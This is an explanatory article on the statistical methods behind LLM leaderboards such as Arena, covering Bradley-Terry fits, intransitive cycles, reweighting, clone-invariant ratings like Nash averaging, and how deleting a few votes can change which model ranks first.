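|---|---|---|---|
| D over A | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| A over B | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| A over C | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| B over D | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| C over D | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| B over C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

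The cyclic part runs from D to A, from A to B and C, and from both back to D. It exists even though the preferences contain no cycle. In the second example, the ranking part is zero and the cyclic part is the entire matrix. Balduzzi and his co-authors prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a win matrix exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every group of three, which means there is no cyclic part.

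This split puts A 50 points below B, while the Bradley-Terry fit puts A 46 points below, because the fit matches totals of probabilities and the split averages log-odds. Both are averages over the pool, so neither measures a strength that A has independently of its opponents. If D leaves, A's score in the ranking part returns from −50 to zero.

Balduzzi and colleagues examined three Go programs that form a cycle. A version of AlphaGo with a network that evaluates positions won 70% of its games against a version with a network that proposes moves. The move-proposing version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the position-evaluating version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five other versions of AlphaGo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When the researchers gave each program two extra numbers to describe cycles, the predicted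 favourite was correct in all three.

### How much this matters in games

Many sets of game results don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but this is often harmless. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that real games do not follow a fixed Bradley-Terry model, but that Elo and its close relatives still predict the next result well. In chess, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Go and the board game Renju, they did better than more elaborate methods that can represent cycles. Those methods have more parameters, so they need more data and may fit noise when there are few games per pair. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), which tests models built for cycles on data about elections, jokes and a fighting game, also remarks that large amounts of intransitivity are rare in practice.

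Studies differ somewhat on whether chess results are transitive. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites earlier work that found violations of transitivity in games between human players. Bertrand and colleagues analysed more than 4.7 million Lichess games and found that the main component of the results was fully transitive when they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games together. Both findings can be true, since a mostly transitive game may still contain some cycles. StarCraft II results looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

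A chess experiment shows how far ratings can move when the opponents change. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, rated chess programs in two ways. He first calculated each program's rating from its score against Stockfish alone, a powerful engine limited to a strength of 2000. He then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all 64,746 games among the study's 20 players, keeping Stockfish fixed at 2000.

| Program | Rating from Stockfish games alone | Rating from all games |
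|---|---|---|
| Otter | 2021 | 1972 |
| ChessLFM with search | 2001 | 1969 |
| CHSM8-PLAYER-BASE | 1890 | 2006 |
| Chess-GPT | 1873 | 1786 |
| Maia-2 | 1657 | 1814 |

Based on its results against Stockfish alone, PLAYER-BASE, one of Badanin's own programs, should have scored about 32% against Otter, but it scored 56%. The full fit predicts 55% for that match but is less accurate for the games against Stockfish, where it predicts 51% and PLAYER-BASE actually scored 35%. The rating rose by 116 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the 95% margins were only about 20 points for the old rating and 10 for the new one.

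Badanin points out that the weakened Stockfish plays strong moves and inserts deliberate mistakes, so a score against it measures how well a program handles one peculiar opponent. The pool for the full fit is also peculiar, because the outside programs never played each other and met only Stockfish and three closely related CHSM8 programs, all three of which gained about 115 points. Badanin writes that one number per program cannot account for the remaining intransitivity, so the published margins are too narrow. Still, the seven strongest programs kept the same order under both methods.

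### How well Arena's votes fit

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues published a win matrix for twelve models, based on human votes. Leaving aside pairs with a win rate of exactly 50%, its 220 groups of three models contain only two cycles. In one, Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral-8x7B 52% of the time, Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 51% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 51% of the time. The other has Gemini Pro in Mixtral's place. Both depend on GPT-3.5 Turbo's narrow lead over Claude 2.1, which rests on 351 battles and has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so chance could easily have produced both cycles.

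Additivity is a stricter test. A Bradley-Terry fit to the 66 pairs in the matrix is within 4 percentage points of the observed win rate for each of the 14 pairs with the most votes, which all have more than 750 battles. Some of its errors follow the same pattern as those in the first example. Gemini Pro won 29% of its battles against GPT-4 Turbo, where the fit predicts 26%, and 39% against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, where the fit predicts 43%.

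A chi-squared test adds up such misses over all the pairs, scaled by the number of battles. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, the total would be about 55 on average. The actual total is about 80, and a total that high would occur by chance once or twice in a hundred cases. This is mild evidence against an exact fit, but the excess could disappear if the published battle counts include ties that the win rates leave out, because the effective number of votes would then be smaller.

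Stronger evidence comes from Bakshi and colleagues, who found that votes between versions of the same model are more decisive than the rating gap implies, so a 50-point gap behaves like one of about 69 points. Additivity fails systematically for these pairs, and companies often have several versions of a model in the pool at once. The order of models can stay the same despite this, since stretching a gap does not reverse it.

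These results suggest that a single number describes most of the differences between models on Arena, with errors of a few percentage points in individual win rates. Errors of that size could change the order of Arena's closely packed leaders, though not the order of models separated by wide gaps. A matrix of the current leaders' results would be a better test, because the twelve-model matrix is nearly three years old and includes models of very different strengths.

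### Cycles among AI judges

Many leaderboards replace human voters with an AI model that reads two answers and picks the better one. The same judge can then easily compare every pair of answers to a prompt. Arena's battles can't provide these comparisons, because each prompt normally gets only two answers.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ran this test on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. AI judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed each judge every pair twice in each order and averaged the results. They then counted how often a judge's preferences among three models' answers to the same instruction were inconsistent.

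| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different in strength | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly ahead, two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar, one clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair among three models would produce a cycle 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced cycles at close to that rate regardless of the models' strengths, and Xu and his co-authors suspect that it couldn't tell the answers apart, so its biases determined its choices. GPT-4 Turbo was far more consistent, and its inconsistencies were most common when all three models were of similar quality.

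These cycles mostly disappeared in the averages. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the researchers compared 20 models over the whole set of instructions and found no cycles in the overall win rates. A few cycles appeared when they dropped the averaging and showed each pair once in a random order. Additivity still failed in the averaged results, so a ranking by win rate against a single baseline model changed with the choice of baseline, for instance between Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus.

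Ranking the models with a Bradley-Terry fit to all pairs raised the rank correlation with Arena from 95.0% to 96.4% on one measure and from 82.1% to 86.3% on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the new ranking is more reliable. The result gives some support for using many opponents, but Arena's ranking is itself a Bradley-Terry fit over a large pool, so part of the agreement may come from the shared method.

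These results do not transfer directly to human votes, because a judge's position bias and its inability to tell good answers apart are faults of that judge, and a crowd of people will have different faults. With human votes, inconsistent verdicts on single prompts can probably still average out, leaving an overall win matrix that is transitive but not additive.

### Reweighting and what "unbiased" means

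Arena has never shown all pairs equally often. In the published matrix, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 met 3,053 times, while Gemini Pro and Llama 2 13B met 30 times. At that time the site concentrated votes on models of similar strength, because ranking such models against each other takes the most votes. In an unweighted fit, the most common pair would have about 100 times as much influence as the rarest.

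To correct this, Chiang and his co-authors weight each battle by the inverse of the probability that the site would draw that pair. Their fit chooses the scores that minimise

Σ (1 / P(Aₜ)) × ℓ(Hₜ, pₜ), summed over all battles t,

where Aₜ is the pair in battle t, P(Aₜ) is the probability of drawing that pair, Hₜ is 1 or 0 depending on which model won, and pₜ is the probability that the scores give to the outcome marked 1. The loss is ℓ(h, p) = −(h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p)), which is small when the scores gave a high probability to what actually happened. A pair with a hundredth of the battles gets a hundred times the weight per battle, so all pairs end up with the same total weight.

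With equal total weights, as in both worked examples, the sum of each model's fitted win probabilities equals the sum of its observed win rates. A model with a higher score has a better fitted chance against every opponent, so its total is always higher too. Leaving aside the style terms Arena has since added, models therefore rank by their average win rate against the rest of the pool, and the fit determines the gaps between their scores.

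The weights matter even in the twelve-model matrix. If each battle counts once, Gemini Pro comes out a few points above Mixtral-8x7B. If each pair counts equally, it comes out about 10 points below, partly because its 42% win rate against Claude 2.1, from 74 battles, then counts as much as its better result against GPT-4 Turbo, from 858. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Counting pairs equally also gives more influence to the noise in the results of rarely shown pairs.

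Whether a score is unbiased, or right on average, depends on what it is meant to estimate. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* calls reweighted scores "unbiased" as estimates of the best Bradley-Terry fit to the current pool when every pair of models counts equally.

Under that definition, the claim holds in the second example. If the site shows pairs that include C twice as often, reweighting halves the weight of each of those battles, and the three models in the cycle return to equal ratings. A company can't gain 46 points in this example just because the site shows a convenient opponent more often.

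Reweighting would not change the result in the first example, because every pair already counts equally there. A still falls 46 points below B when D joins. The score is an unbiased estimate both before and after D joins, but of a different quantity each time. The pool's membership acts as a set of weights that no formula corrects, because ten models with D's advantage over A have ten times the influence of one, even if the ten are near-copies of a single model.

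The claim also holds only if every pair of models has some chance of meeting, which the proofs by Chiang and colleagues assume. A pair that never meets has no votes to reweight. The 427 models on the leaderboard of November 2026 form 90,951 pairs, so even if Arena had spread its 9.2 million votes evenly, each pair would have only about 100. For pairs without any votes, the scores rely on the assumption that score gaps add up.

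Arena says in its policy, last updated in April 2026, that its regression uses reweighting, and it also describes the reweighting in its announcement of the *Arena-Rank* package. Anyone can read the package's code, but outsiders cannot recalculate the full leaderboard with and without the weights because Arena releases only a fraction of its votes.

Weighting every pair equally is defensible, but other choices would be just as defensible. Equal weighting counts a battle between two obsolete models from 2023 as much as one between the current leaders. Someone choosing among the five best models might prefer a fit to only the battles among those five. For someone choosing between A and B, the most relevant evidence is the results of their direct battles, which show no difference in the first example.

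## Near-copies in the pool and ratings that ignore them

A near-copy is a model that has almost the same win rates against the other models as another model in the pool. Companies often have several versions of a model on Arena at once, and some of these may be near-copies. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, adding any model, including a near-copy, would not change the rating gaps between the existing models. But when a single rating per model can't capture voters' preferences, near-copies can change the order of the ranking.

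In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 76% of the time, all three models have the same rating. If an exact copy of C joins the pool, it beats A 76% of the time, loses to B 76% of the time and splits its battles with C evenly. If every pair counts equally, A's win rates add up to 0.76 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 1.24, and B's add up to 0.24 + 0.76 + 0.76 = 1.76. C and its copy each total 1.50. In the fitted ratings, A is 46 points below C and B is 46 points above C, so B leads A by 92 points.

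Counting C's battles double gives the same ratings as adding a copy of C. Arena's reweighting restores the tie when the battles are counted double, but it can't when a copy is added, because the copy counts as a separate model. A then has two opponents of C's type, and each of those pairs already has an equal share of the weight.

With k models of C's type in the pool, A is x points below them and B is x points above them, where

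k / (1 + 10^(x/400)) + 1 / (1 + 10^(2x/400)) = 0.24k + 0.76.

| Copies of C added | B's lead over A in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 92 |
| 2 | 149 |
| 4 | 219 |
| 10 | 302 |
| 100 | 388 |

As more copies of C are added, the battles between A and B have less effect on the ratings. Both models' ratings come to depend almost entirely on their results against C, which put A 200 points below C and B 200 points above it, so B's lead over A approaches 400 points. With ten copies, the ratings predict that B will beat A 85% of the time, but B still wins only 24% of their battles.

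Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same cycle and win rates of 99%. They average each model's log-odds over the pool, which at first gives all three models a score of zero. After one copy of C joins, A's average falls to −1.15 and B's rises to +1.15, or about −200 and +200 points on the Elo scale. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same four models puts B about 179 points ahead of A instead of 400.

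### Who gains from a copy

In this example, the copy hurts C's developer. C was tied for first and is now behind B, which benefits because it beats both versions of C. A developer who wanted to exploit the effect would add models that its best model beats by unusually wide margins.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested a broader form of this tactic on public leaderboard data. They call it "strategic nomination", which means inserting irrelevant models to raise the rank of a chosen one. They also tested strategic voting and strategic choice of prompts. Each manipulation could lift a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. Typical gains may be much smaller.

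A large pool dilutes the effect of each copy. Suppose A, B and C share the pool with 97 models that win exactly half their battles against everyone. One copy of C then puts B less than 4 points ahead of A, and ten copies put B about 33 points ahead. Ten copies would still matter on Arena, where 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in November 2026.

Ordinary versions of a real model probably have a weaker effect than copies in this cycle. Bakshi and colleagues found that a 50-point gap between versions of the same model behaves like a 69-point gap. If that holds here, ten smaller versions would raise the rating of a company's best model by about one point in a pool of 427.

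Copies can also make predicted win rates less accurate when there is no cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one model of each kind, a Bradley-Terry fit gives A about a 78% chance against C. With ten copies of B, the paper's Elo ratings give A only a 63% chance. The order A, B, C is still correct, but the many close results against B outweigh A's wide margin over C.

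Developers can also gain from copies through luck. Two identical models get slightly different ratings from a finite number of votes, and the higher rating is more likely to be too high. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) shows, in theory and in simulations calibrated to Arena data, when this makes it worthwhile to enter copies. It proposes a mechanism called You-Rank-We-Rank, which uses developers' rankings of their own models. Under this mechanism, a developer can't improve its rank much by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. The methods in the rest of this section stop copies from distorting the ratings when the win rates are known, but they don't remove the luck in measuring those rates.

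### Developers who follow the rating

Redundant prompts can distort a rating just as redundant models can, because the rating averages over both. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated what happens when developers build whatever raises their rating. They chose a simulation because they couldn't rerun the real development of language models or separate the pursuit of ratings from developers' other motives.

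Each simulated model has a level of ability in each of several skills, and each prompt is a mix of those skills, with shares that add up to one. The margin of model i over model j on a prompt is

Σ p(s) × (mᵢ(s) − mⱼ(s)), summed over all skills s,

where p(s) is the prompt's share of skill s and m(s) is a model's ability in it. In each round, a developer tries random improvements until it finds a model that ranks first, and then releases it. In one version of the simulation, the prompts stay the same. In the other, each round also adds a prompt, the best of 64 candidates. When the developers follow Elo, the best prompt is the one that separates the existing models most, which is also how the benchmark Arena-Hard selects prompts.

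Over 32 runs with Elo ratings, the models became steadily more specialised. They improved on whichever skills the initial prompts tested most, and the added prompts strengthened this trend.

Suppose the prompts are, on average, 50% code, 30% mathematics and 20% prose. Under the formula, one unit of improvement in code raises a model's average margin by 0.5, while one unit in prose raises it by only 0.2. A developer who wants the highest rating therefore works on code. The new models then differ most in code, so prompts about code separate them best, and the prompt set shifts further towards code.

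When the simulated developers instead followed the equilibrium ratings that Liu and his co-authors propose, successive models improved on different skills and the prompts stayed varied. We can't tell from the simulation how strong either incentive is in practice, because the simulated developers care only about the leaderboard and find every skill equally easy to improve.

### Nash averaging

In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a rating that ignores copies. It replaces the plain average over all opponents with an average over a carefully chosen mixture of them.

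The mixture is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a two-player game. Each player picks a model without seeing the other's choice, and may pick at random with any probabilities. One player's payoff is the number of Elo points by which its model beats the other player's model, and the other player loses the same amount. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so no single model beats the mixture on average.

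Let a, b and c be the weights of the three models in the cycle. A's average gap against the mixture is 200b − 200c, B's is 200c − 200a and C's is 200a − 200b. None of these can be above zero, so b ≤ c ≤ a ≤ b, and each weight must be one third.

When a copy of C joins, c becomes the total weight of C and its copy, because the two have the same results against everyone. The inequalities are unchanged, so the total is still one third. Any split of that third between C and its copy gives an equilibrium. Nash averaging uses the mixture with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread one, so C and its copy get one sixth each. Each model's score is its average gap against the mixture.

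| Model | Plain average gap | Weight in the mixture | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | +50 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

Balduzzi and his co-authors prove that exact copies never change the scores, a property called clone invariance. But the equilibrium may give most models no weight. If one model beats every other, the mixture consists of that model alone, and the other models' scores depend only on their battles with it. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the gaps between these scores are the same as in an ordinary fit, but they are estimated from far fewer votes. If Arena's votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 100 battles, and the score of a model evenly matched with the leader would have a 95% margin of about ±68 points.

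The method can also weight tasks, with one player choosing models and the other choosing the tasks hardest for them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* applied this version to eight game-playing programs and 54 Atari games. Four games received all the weight, and four programs tied for first. After the researchers added a human player and a program that moves at random, four games again received all the weight, but only one was among the original four.

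The result was similar on AgentBench, which tests language models on eight practical tasks. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping, but Nash averaging gave weight to only two tasks and put 86.5% of it on web shopping. GPT-4 therefore tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Scores can also jump when two models are almost evenly matched. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in log-odds. A beats B about 82% of the time, B beats C about as often, and A and C are almost even. If C has the slightest advantage over A, the three models form a cycle and all score zero. If A has the slightest advantage over C, A is unbeaten and gets all the weight. B then drops to about 261 points below A because its wins over C no longer count. A few votes between A and C could decide which result a leaderboard shows. This could easily happen on Arena, where only a few points often separate the leaders.

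Balduzzi and his co-authors acknowledge that users may have good reasons to disagree with the weights. The scores are also harder to interpret than ordinary ratings. A and B both score zero in the cycle, but A beats B 76% of the time.

### Prompts as a third player

Liu and colleagues treat an Arena battle as a game with three players. Two of them, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model, and the third picks a prompt. The king's payoff ranges from −1 to 1, depending on how much a judge prefers its model's answer to the rebel's, and the rebel gets the opposite. The prompt player's payoff is higher when the judge's preference is stronger, whichever answer it favors. If the rebel picks the same model as the king, the rebel gets −1, which discourages the two from settling on one model.

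A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king switched from its equilibrium strategy to that model. The best models have a rating of zero, and a model that would lower the king's payoff has a negative rating.

With three players, the game can have many equilibria that lead to different ratings, and choosing the one with the highest entropy no longer guarantees that copies have no effect. Liu and his co-authors show this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers each swerve or go straight. In the highest-entropy equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. If both drivers get a second, identical option to go straight, the highest-entropy equilibrium becomes one in which one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. This changes the ratings of both options, even though the drivers can't do anything new.

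To fix this, the researchers define a measure called affinity entropy, which treats similar options as partly the same. For exact copies, and with the setting they used, it reduces to

1 − Σ M(g)², summed over all groups g of identical options,

where M(g) is the total probability of a group. Dividing a group's probability among more copies doesn't change the result. The method starts from the mixture with the highest affinity entropy, which gives each group the same total weight. At this point the players choose almost at random. The method then reduces the randomness step by step and follows the equilibrium as it changes.

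Liu and colleagues tested the ratings on 17 language models and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They collected eight judgments for each pair of models on each prompt, four with the answers in each order. Without redundant prompts, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, and only a few models moved by one or two places.

The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, Gemini had fallen substantially in the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings even after 500. When they added small random differences to the copies' results, the guarantee no longer applied, but the equilibrium ranking changed only gradually, even with 1,000 extra prompts.

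The experiment is good evidence that the method resists redundant prompts, but weaker evidence that it resists near-copies of models, because it didn't add any. Gemini may also have favoured its own answers, and the researchers warn against treating their ranking as objective. This possible bias matters less for the comparison with Elo, because both methods used the same judgments.

A variant of the method that lets the players coordinate their choices gave a three-way tie for first between GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each gained most from comparisons with models of its own family. Liu and his co-authors suspect that developers choose which models to release partly based on how well those models compare with the company's earlier or smaller ones.

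The experiment needed 544,000 judgments to cover the 136 pairs formed by its 17 models. The researchers report that their calculations can handle tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware, but only tens of models, while Arena lists hundreds.

### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to ignore copies without choosing among equilibria. Suppose a coordinator draws a combination of two models and a prompt at random and tells each player which option to play. An option's deviation gain is how much a player would gain, on average, by always playing that option instead of following the coordinator. If no deviation gain is above zero, the players have no reason to disobey, and the coordinator's probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium.

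The ratings come from a repeated calculation:

1. Find the probabilities that make the largest deviation gain as low as possible.
2. Give that gain as a rating to the options that prevent it from going lower.
3. Keep those ratings fixed and repeat the calculation for the remaining options.

Copies don't affect the ratings because a copy always has the same deviation gain as the original, and repeating a number in a list doesn't change the list's maximum. Several sets of probabilities may solve the problem, but they all produce the same ratings.

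Marris and his co-authors prove this for any number of players, whether or not the players' interests are directly opposed. They also prove that if one option does at least as well as another in every situation, it never gets a lower rating. For two players with opposed interests, the method gives the same results as Nash averaging apart from a constant, so the models in the cycle still tie.

The method requires a result for every model on every prompt or task. Arena can't provide this because each battle compares only two answers, so Marris and colleagues used LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first. Each was strong on a different task, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. The tie fairly describes models with different strengths, but it doesn't help someone who needs to pick one.

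The calculation uses linear programming, for which fast software exists, but the problem grows quickly. With 427 models and 500 prompts, the coordinator has about 91 million combinations to choose from, before any shortcuts that exploit symmetry.

### Rankings from majorities

Near-copies also cause trouble in elections, where two similar candidates can split the vote and let a third one win. Nicolaus Tideman made independence of clones a formal criterion for voting rules in 1987.

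*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* applies voting rules to AI systems, treating each task as a voter that ranks the systems, or each game as a vote between its players. The rules combine these rankings or votes without assuming that each system has a numerical strength. The paper lists three of the rules it compares as clone-proof: ranked pairs, Schulze's method and maximal lotteries.

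Ranked pairs is the easiest to follow. It goes through the head-to-head results from the widest margin to the narrowest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. Suppose A beats B 76% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The rule accepts A over B and B over C, then rejects C over A, so the ranking is A, B, C. Adding a copy of C repeats C's results against A and B, so A stays first.

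In this uneven cycle, a Bradley-Terry fit with equal weights also puts A first before the copy joins, 51 points ahead of B. With the copy in the pool, B leads by 14 points.

Maximal lotteries use almost the same game as Nash averaging, except that the payoff is the number of votes by which one model beats another. The rule gives each model a probability of winning. In the uneven cycle, maximal lotteries would give A, B and C each some chance of winning, Nash averaging would score all three at zero, and ranked pairs puts A first. Leaderboard operators who want to ignore copies therefore still have to choose between methods that disagree about the winner.

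To get a full ranking from maximal lotteries, the researchers remove the winners and repeat the calculation. On AgentBench, this put GPT-4 alone in first place, while Nash averaging tied it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first result fits GPT-4's seven wins better.

Voting rules discard information about strength, as Marris and colleagues point out. Ranked pairs uses the size of a majority only to decide which result to accept first, and its final ranking doesn't show how often one model will beat another. The method also depends on correctly identifying which model in each pair has the majority, and with 100 votes, a 55% majority could easily be due to chance. Computation is a smaller problem, since the running time of ranked pairs and Schulze's method grows with the cube of the number of models, which is manageable for a few hundred.

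In an experiment on about 31,000 games of Diplomacy between human players, two voting rules, approval voting and Copeland's method, predicted the final order of the players better than Elo did. Neither rule is clone-proof, and the experiment left out the three rules that are, so it doesn't show whether clone-proof rules predict results well.

### Whether repeated prompts should count

If a third of Arena's visitors want help with code, a leaderboard for those visitors should arguably give code a third of the weight. A method that ignores redundant prompts may give code much less, because it treats prompts as copies of each other when they rank the models the same way. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects to Nash averaging because it ignores copies of a task, so an evaluator can't make a task more important by repeating it. The three clone-proof voting rules in that paper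 ignore copies of models but still count every task.

Liu and colleagues reply that ignoring copies of models is not enough for a site where anyone can submit prompts. Marris and colleagues add that someone could raise a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that it handles well, and that Arena's visitors may not represent the people who use language models.

The objection to ignoring copies is weak for *models*, because the number of versions a company enters reflects its release plans and gives almost no information about what users need. The objection is much stronger for prompts, because a topic's popularity is information about demand, even if Arena's visitors are an imperfect sample. A leaderboard can filter out repeated prompts, as Arena does, without treating every popular topic as redundant.

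Arena doesn't use a clone-invariant method, and its reweighted Bradley-Terry fit gives each copy the full influence of a separate model. Liu, Marris and their co-authors tested their ratings on existing benchmark data and don't report that any public leaderboard has adopted them.

Arena could reduce the effect of copies without abandoning the Bradley-Terry model. If C and its copy each had half the usual weight in their battles against A and B, the models in the original cycle would have equal ratings again. But Arena would have to decide how similar two models must be to share a weight, and developers could try to make their versions just different enough to avoid sharing.

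## How a few votes elsewhere in the pool can change the ranking

Battles between two models can change the rating of a third, even in a pool with no copies and no cycles, because the Bradley-Terry fit uses indirect evidence. If A has battled only B, and B has battled C, the fit compares A with C through B.

Suppose A won 60 of its 100 battles against B, and B and C each won 50 of their 100 battles against each other. These results don't conflict, so the fit matches both exactly and puts A 70 points ahead of both B and C. B and C then have another 100 battles, and C wins 70 of them. C has now won 120 of its 200 battles against B, which puts it 70 points ahead of B and level with A, even though A was in none of the new battles.

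If C is better than B, and A is only a little better than B, then A's early lead over C was probably too large, and it makes sense to adjust the ratings. But A's position relative to C now depends on two sets of results, and chance can distort either of them.

Direct battles between A and C reduce the effect. If A had also won 60 of 100 battles against C, the new votes would cut its lead over C from 70 points to 43 and raise its lead over B from 70 to 99. In a pool of equally strong models where every pair has had the same number of battles, a vote between B and C changes only those two models' ratings relative to the rest. Real pools are less even, so a vote can also shift the ratings of models that have had many of their battles against B or C.

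### Why upsets weigh most

In the score equation, a loss adds nothing to a model's actual wins, but it raises the model's predicted wins by its chance of winning that battle. The fit then lowers the model's rating until the two totals match again. The gap to close is 0.5 wins after a loss to an equally rated opponent and 0.91 wins after a loss to an opponent rated 400 points lower.

These gaps can be turned into rating points with a conversion given in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026), where one unit of log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. For a model with 1,000 battles against equal opponents, each extra rating point raises its predicted wins by 1,000 × 0.25 / 174, or 1.44. Dividing the gap by 1.44 gives the number of points that one more loss takes off the model's rating.

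| Opponent in the lost battle | Gap in wins | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 400 points higher | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Rated 400 points lower | 0.91 | 0.63 |

These figures are calculated with the opponents' ratings held fixed. After 10,000 battles, each drop in rating would be a tenth as large. Deleting an old loss raises the model's rating, and starting with losses to weak opponents usually raises it with the fewest deletions.

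### Searching for influential votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab studied how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. One of their data sets has 57,477 human votes from Arena. Trying every possible deletion is infeasible, because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose just 57 of those votes, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*.

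The researchers instead estimate the influence of each vote separately. If vote n counted slightly more, the fitted strengths would change in proportion to

H⁻¹ × xₙ × (yₙ − pₙ).

Here yₙ is 1 or 0 depending on which model won, and pₙ is the predicted probability that yₙ is 1. The vector xₙ has +1 for one model in the battle, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The matrix H describes how much evidence connects the models, so a vote has more influence where there is little other evidence.

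For a given pair of models, the method finds the votes that do most to keep the higher-ranked one ahead. It deletes them and refits the Bradley-Terry model exactly to the remaining votes. To test the top five, it compares models inside the group with models outside it, starting with the closest pairs, and stops when a deletion makes a pair switch places. On about 50,000 votes, this takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

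Every reported change of rank is real, even if the approximation is poor, because the exact refit confirms it. The search can still miss smaller sets of votes, for example when several votes matter together but none stands out alone, so the reported numbers are upper limits on the minimum number of votes needed. The paper also prints the influence formula with an extra factor of pₙ(1 − pₙ), which doesn't follow from its general formula. With that factor, the search would prioritise losses in which the model was about a two-to-one favourite, ahead of bigger upsets. If the software includes the factor, the true minimum could be lower still.

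### Two votes out of 57,477

Deleting two votes changed the leader in the human Arena data, where the November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-4 Turbo held the top two places. Both votes were losses by the January version, to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which the paper's main text ranks 43rd and 45th. Deleting a model's losses can only raise its ranking, so the January version must have moved from second to first. The paper describes the change in both directions, and The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that the January version fell from first to second, which is impossible.

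One voter had asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and the other wanted C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4 Turbo's answer clearly better each time. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention. That is plausible, but GPT-4 Turbo's answer came first in both comparisons, so position bias may have influenced GPT-5.1's judgments. A search for influential upsets also tends to find odd votes, so these two are weak evidence of how often Arena's voters make mistakes.

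The researchers ran the same test on other Arena data sets, on MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written multi-turn questions, and on two sports.

| Data | Judges | Votes or games | Deleted to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, chat | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Arena, chat | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Arena, images | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
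| Arena, web development | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In every deletion examined, each deleted battle involved at least one of the two models that changed places. But research on vote manipulation has found that battles between other models can also change a model's rank.

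### Why some rankings were steadier

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is steadier because its questions separate models well and its human judges are experts, mostly graduate students. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because the MT-bench data with AI judges was also steadier than all the crowdsourced data. MT-bench also has only six models, so the average model takes part in a third of the battles, compared with one in 22 in a pool of 45 models. In the larger pools, most of the votes in the denominator therefore have little to do with first place. This lowers the percentages for those pools, but it accounts for only a fraction of the difference.

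The gap between the models' scores better explains how many votes must be deleted to change the ranking. In the human Arena data, that number varied greatly from one part of the ranking to another, although the same people had cast the votes.

| Group whose membership changed | Votes deleted |
|---|---|
| First place | 2 |
| Top 3 | 29 |
| Top 5 | 3 |
| Top 10 | 1 |
| Top 20 | 1 |

Deleting one of Gemini Pro's wins over Mixtral-8x7B changed the top ten. The two models' ratings are so close that their order in Arena's published win matrix also depends on how the fit weights the battles.

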